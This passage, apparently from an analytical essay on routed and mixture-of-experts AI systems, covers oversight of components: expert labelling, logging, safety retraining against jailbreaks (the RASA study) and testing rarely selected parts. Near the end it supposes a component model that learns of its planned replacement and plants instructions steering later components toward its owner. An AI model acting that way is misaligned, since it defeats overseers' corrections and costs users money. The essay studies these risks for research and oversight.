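Separate goals can even improve a system's performance. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues simulated an animal with four bodily needs on a grid where each corner held a concentration of a different resource. The level of each need started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. Standing near the right resource raised the level, and every step lowered it by 0.004. The animal saw the 3 × 3 squares around it and its own four levels, and it had 30,000 steps in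 a single life to learn to keep those levels near their targets.

Researchers compared a single network trained to satisfy four needs with four smaller networks, each trained to satisfy one. Each system had about 1.09 million weights in total and received the same inputs. The four-network system added up its networks' values for each action and usually took the action with the highest total.

The single network needed a long initial period of random exploration, and its results improved as this period increased up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module explores whenever another has more influence over the agent's actions. If the thirst module leads the agent to water, the hunger module learns about a part of the grid it would not have visited on its own.

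In another test, the team fixed one level at 20 halfway through, far above anything the networks had encountered. Across 50 runs, the modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single network's levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover.

Part of this difference may come from the reward formula instead of the division into modules. The single network's reward was the reduction in

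D = √( Σ_i (h_i* − h_i)⁴ )

where h_i is the current level of need i and h_i* is its target. Suppose three needs are each 1 unit from their targets and the fourth is exactly on target. Correcting one of the three reduces D from 1.73 to 1.41, for a reward of 0.32. Once the fourth level is stuck at 20, which is 15 units too high, the same correction earns only about 0.002. A module's reward depends on its own need alone, so it would earn 1 in both cases. A fairer comparison would give the single network the sum of the four modules' rewards.

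The modules also learned by standard Q-learning, so each learned as though it would control the next step. This did not paralyse the agent, perhaps because the team used a discount factor of 0.5, which gave distant rewards fairly little weight.

In a larger *PNAS* study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg and colleagues again found that modular agents explored without being told to and coped better with changing environments. They also found that these agents scaled well as the number of conflicting needs grew. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes the modules as independent subagents that compete when the system selects an action. That competition differs from a router's because in the 2022 design every module's values count in every decision.

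### What could restore coherence

A shared reward is the simplest remedy if engineers can retrain the components. If the pepperoni lover and the mushroom lover both learned from the sum of their rewards, neither would gain by paying for a reversal. But components like those in the maze example could still keep different goals that never came into conflict during training.

Bargaining leaves the components' goals unchanged, but it requires components that can describe a deal, predict its effects and keep to it, which rules out ordinary experts. Complete models could write an agreement into the record of the task, but the router might call a third model that had never agreed to it. Engineers could enforce a rule that no component may undo a paid step without the other's consent. Under this rule, the pepperoni lover in the pizza example, who acts first, would pay 1 unit for pepperoni, and the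 mushroom lover could not reverse the trade. The system would keep 9 of its 10 units, but the mushroom lover would get nothing. Auctions can also coordinate components without changing their goals, under the conditions described earlier. Chang and colleagues compare the result to a corporation, which seems to maximise profit like a single agent although its employees are each solving their own problems.

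A router that takes the future into account looks more promising, because it works even with components that can't bargain. Suppose its reward is the combined value of the toppings to both components, minus the fees. Either topping is worth 3 units per step, so ten steps without a trade earn 30, while alternating earns 20. The router would learn to avoid the trades. A fixed penalty for switching is cruder because it also discourages useful handovers. The adapters in the simulated house completed fewer tasks when one of them stayed in charge for nearly the whole episode.

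This remedy makes the system coherent by the standard of the router's reward, so nothing protects a goal that the reward leaves out. The router also has to predict what each component will do, and its predictions become unreliable if another company retrains one of the models.

Joint finetuning could bring the components' goals closer together, but it can lower performance, as it did for the harm-correcting adapters on one test. It is also impossible when the companies that own the models won't share the weights. In that case the engineers can still train the router, but they can influence those models only through instructions and context.

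## What distinct goals would mean for oversight

Engineers who can't retrain a component can still record what it does, test it, and stop the router from selecting it. Dividing a system into components makes some of this easier than with a single network, but it also creates behaviour that ordinary tests can miss.

### Recording and labelling routes

A router makes definite selections, so engineers can log them exactly. The log is more useful when the router chooses among larger parts. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 experts in each of 48 layers, so an answer of 1,000 tokens produces 384,000 entries. A travel agent that routes among whole models might produce five entries for a booking, and a reader would see at once that the hotel chain's model wrote the recommendation. Logs are therefore easiest to read when a system routes among whole models, which is also when distinct goals are most likely.

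To make sense of the longer log, an overseer needs to know what each expert does. Herbst and colleagues automatically labeled nearly 900 experts in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B alone. Most of their labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often scored above 0.9. The F1 score combines precision (of the passages the label picks out, the share that activated the expert) with recall (of the passages that activated the expert, the share the label picks out).

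Lasy and colleagues tested the same labelling method more strictly, and it averaged only 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE. Their own method, which builds each label from many features, averaged 0.492 and 0.602 on the same models. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from Herbst and colleagues, because the two tests used different mixes of passages. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so answering "active" every time would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 active passages for every 85 inactive ones, so it would score 0.26. They also rejected matches based only on a shared word.

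The stricter mix is closer to an overseer's situation, since any one expert handles a small share of tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, the newer method had an average precision of 0.47 and an average recall of 0.64. With those values, a label would pick out about 10 of the 15 active passages and wrongly pick out about 11 of the 85 others. An overseer could use such a label to decide what to investigate, but not to certify that an expert is harmless. Labeling is difficult partly because a single expert can respond to unrelated subjects. One responded both to instructions for the C and C++ compilers and to herbs and spices. Herbst and colleagues warn that a short label can hide interactions between experts or quirks of the data, and advise against treating labels alone as a safety guarantee.

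*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* argues that a token's route across layers is a better unit to interpret than a single expert. The study took about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text and grouped those that had the same top-ranked expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained English and Chinese words for "overseas", and another the brand names Adidas, Lenovo and McDonald's.

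That second group also shows that a route can leave out which word is being written. The study splits each hidden state into a part that can affect the router's selection and a part that cannot. Clusters based on the first part contained an average of 4.3 different tokens in a sample of ten, compared with 1.1 for clusters based on the second. The identity of a word is therefore mostly in the part that doesn't affect routing. Someone reading a log of routes might learn that the travel agent was writing a brand name, but not which hotel chain it named. It would also be impossible to label every route in advance, because nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion of them.

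Wang and colleagues, who explain routing by the geometry of hidden states, are more sceptical that people can interpret it. When different models answered the same mathematics question, the experts they used overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. Router confidence was lower on shuffled or reversed text, however, so overseers could use unusually low confidence in the logs to detect unfamiliar inputs without needing labels.

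### Removing or repairing a faulty part

Replacing BAR's mathematics expert had little effect on other skills, and removing GRAFT's adapter almost eliminated the cheating it had absorbed. In both cases, training had put the behaviour in a known part of the system. *Monet* describes a model with about 250,000 small experts per layer, each encouraged to learn a narrow task so that engineers can selectively remove abilities such as Python coding or writing toxic text.

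Removing an expert is less dependable in an ordinary model. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, removed one expert from one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B when the model had selected it for text about religion or clock times. This did not reliably harm the model's predictions more than removing a comparable expert did. The rest of the model may have compensated, although the clock-time test could hardly have detected a drop in probability, since the probability started at 99.98%. If a goal depended on many experts, removing the one with the most suspicious label might leave the goal intact.

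Retraining can also miss the faulty part. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. They argue that ordinary safety training, which adjusts all the weights, can succeed by sending these prompts to experts that already favour refusal, leaving the experts that contributed to the harmful answers largely unchanged.

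Their alternative, RASA, alternates between training experts and training the router:

1. Pair a harmful request that the model refuses with a disguised version that it answers.
2. Find the experts that run more often on the disguised version.
3. Freeze the router and train only those experts to refuse. They make up about 10 to 15% of the total.
4. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat the disguised version more like the plain one.

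To find out how much of the improvement depended on routing, the team made each trained model use the original model's routes while it read the prompt. The table gives the share of OLMoE's answers that a judge model rated harmless, for three published kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 10% | 24% |
| Ordinary safety training | 99% | 100% | 100% |
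| The same, with original routes | 61% | 54% | 55% |
| RASA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with original routes | 94% | 96% | 96% |

With the original routes restored, the model given ordinary training still did better than the original model, so the training had repaired some experts. But much of its apparent safety disappeared. Ordinary training had changed the routing five to nine times as much as RASA had, so restoring the old routes was a bigger disturbance. Some of the drop could also come from forcing the experts to work with routes they no longer fitted, since they had learned alongside the new router. Testing an equally large but unrelated change of routes would have provided a useful comparison.

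Swapping experts between the original model and the RASA model gives more direct evidence that safety behaviour can be concentrated in some experts. Copying only the repaired experts into the original model raised the share of harmless answers from 10% to 74%. Putting the old weights back into the repaired experts of the RASA model lowered the share from 100% to 31%. Doing the same to randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 92%, but that comparison is weak because RASA had never changed most of those experts.

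After the repair trained Qwen3 against all three jailbreaks, the model refused 24% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 5%, though ordinary training raised this to at least 50%. Training against persuasion alone left it answering nearly all the harmful requests disguised in the other two ways. Even a version of RASA built for conversations gave harmless results only 45 to 55% of the time against an attacker that adapted over several turns. None of this requires an expert that resists correction, since a fault can survive training when there is an easier way to reduce the loss than fixing it.

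### Components that tests rarely reach

A test of the whole system may never run a component that the router seldom selects. If the router selects it in a share p of episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random episodes is

P(seen) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a component runs in a fraction p of episodes, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) random episodes, or about 3/p when p is small. A component that runs in 1 of 10,000 episodes needs about 30,000. Twenty such components, selected independently, need about 60,000 for a 95% chance of seeing them all.

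Seeing a component run once is a weak test of its goals. Suppose it runs in 1 of every 10,000 episodes and promotes the wrong outcome in 1 of every 50 of those. A tester would need about 1.5 million random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. A service that handles a million tasks a day would run the component about 100 times and produce about two bad outcomes.

Load balancing makes this problem less common among token-level experts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found that only three of one model's 8,192 experts never ran in 50 batches of validation text. When a system routes between whole models, developers often intend some to be selected rarely. They may reserve one model for dangerous requests or for users in distress, where a mistake would be especially serious.

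Engineers can override the router and run the component alone. If the fault still appeared in 1 of 50 runs, they would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, instead of 1.5 million. But the component usually gets many of its inputs from other components, so the engineers' test inputs may differ from its usual ones.

A system might use one model to summarise suppliers' invoices and another to pay them. Tested alone on complete invoices, the payment model detects when a supplier's bank account has changed and requests confirmation. In the full system it receives only summaries, and the first model leaves out account changes because it treats them as clerical details. The payment model therefore pays a fraudster despite having passed its test. Testing a model in isolation can also make it look more dangerous than it would be in the full system, by provoking harmful behaviour on inputs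 that the router would never send.

Replaying inputs from the log would be more realistic, but a rarely selected component has few logged inputs to replay. The replay also stops being accurate once the component does something different from the first time. For example, if it sends a new query to the other components, the log contains no reply.

### Approving parts and approving the whole

Even accurate tests of every part don't show whether the combination is safe. One component may have permission to read customers' records but not to send messages, while another may send messages but not read records. Each restriction looks sensible on its own, but if the first component can pass text to the second, the system can send a customer's records to a stranger. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With ten components, a four-step task has 10,000 possible sequences if components can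 repeat.

Distinct goals add the difficulty seen earlier with the finisher and the guard, whose separately reasonable choices left the whole system worse off.

A new router can change the system's behaviour without any change to the components. Suppose 95% of requests are routine and 5% are unusual. Model A fails on 0.1% of routine requests and 10% of unusual ones, while model B fails on 1% of either kind. A router that sends routine requests to A and unusual ones to B gives an overall failure rate of 0.145%. If an update saves money by sending half the unusual requests to A, the rate rises to 0.37%, even though both models would still pass every test they had passed before.

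Athmaram and colleagues produced a change of this kind inside one model. While the model was completing type annotations in Python code, they made the router favour the experts that usually handle the colon in a clock time, without changing the experts' weights. The share of digits in the output rose from 8.7% to 79.2%. When they made the router favour random experts instead, the share was 1.8%. Changing the routes for only the first four tokens raised the share to 60%, apparently because each digit made further digits more likely.

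Routes associated with a topic had much less effect on the text. Favouring the experts for religion raised the probability of religious words to 0.83%, from 0.12% with random experts, but hardly changed what the model wrote. The intervention was also stronger than ordinary routing, giving the favoured expert a gate weight of about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for a top-ranked expert in normal use. Altered routing can also weaken a model's refusals. An approval should therefore cover a specific router and set of components, and changing either should prompt a new test of the whole system.

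Responsibility is hard to trace when users don't know which model answered. If the travel agent recommends an overpriced room, the hotel chain may have trained the model that wrote the recommendation, another company may have trained the router, and the travel company may have combined them. It seems reasonable to hold the travel company responsible first, because it chose the components and can stop using any of them. But to find the cause, it would need a record of which versions of the router and components ran and what text each component received.

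Telling the traveller that a hotel chain's model wrote the advice would also help, because the traveller could then treat it like advice from a salesperson. Giving only the model's name may not be enough, because its owner could retrain the model and keep the name.

### Bounded services and resistance to correction

K. Eric Drexler makes the most developed case for building AI from separate parts in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposes that highly capable AI could consist of many services, including services that develop new ones. Each would complete a bounded task with limited time and resources. He argues that such a system is not equivalent to a single agent maximising a utility function, even if its services act rationally. The services can compete and check one another, and he considers collusion between them fragile and easy to disrupt.

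Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this arrangement with the way institutions handle large projects. Some teams generate plans, and decision-makers choose which plan to follow. Operational units then carry out tasks with fixed scopes and budgets while others monitor the results. Safety comes from the division of authority, so it doesn't depend on controlling what every participant wants.

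Good evidence supports the descriptive part of this case. Several of the routed systems described earlier divide tasks among specialised models, and Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, credits Drexler with anticipating before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first appear as many interacting services. This evidence doesn't show that such systems are easier to correct. Drexler accepts that the approach mitigates control problems without solving them, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study. His claim about collusion also predates components that can exchange long messages in ordinary language, so it needs testing on current systems.

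Limits on each task don't necessarily limit a component's total effect. The hotel chain's model might be allowed to make only one recommendation per call. If the router calls it 10,000 times a month and it adds an average of $15 to each booking, travellers lose $150,000 a month, although no single call exceeds its limits. Monitoring has to add up the results across calls to catch this.

However, a component with its own goal might work against a correction. If the chain's model learned from the shared record that the travel company planned to replace it, it could leave instructions that led later components to keep choosing the chain. To do this on purpose, a component needs information about the planned correction, a way to interfere with it, and a goal that the correction would frustrate. A token-level expert is very unlikely to have all three, but a complete model with access to shared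 files might, particularly if it keeps working between conversations. Drexler's bounds could remove the information and the ability to interfere by restricting what each component can read and change, even if its goal remained.

There is little experimental evidence that routed components deliberately resist correction or removal. RASA's results show that faulty experts can survive a correction, but they survived because of the training method. The analysis of *Economy of Minds* shows that a cartel of agents could stay solvent when better agents were available, but not that agents would form one to avoid removal.

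To test this directly, experimenters could fine-tune one model to favour a particular supplier and place it in a purchasing system with shared notes. In half the runs, the notes would mention a plan to retrain that model, and in the other half a plan to retrain an unrelated one. If the model steered later components towards its supplier more often when its own retraining was planned, it would be responding to the planned correction. The experimenters could then remove the model's write access to the notes and repeat the runs, to see whether Drexler's kind of boundary stops the steering.
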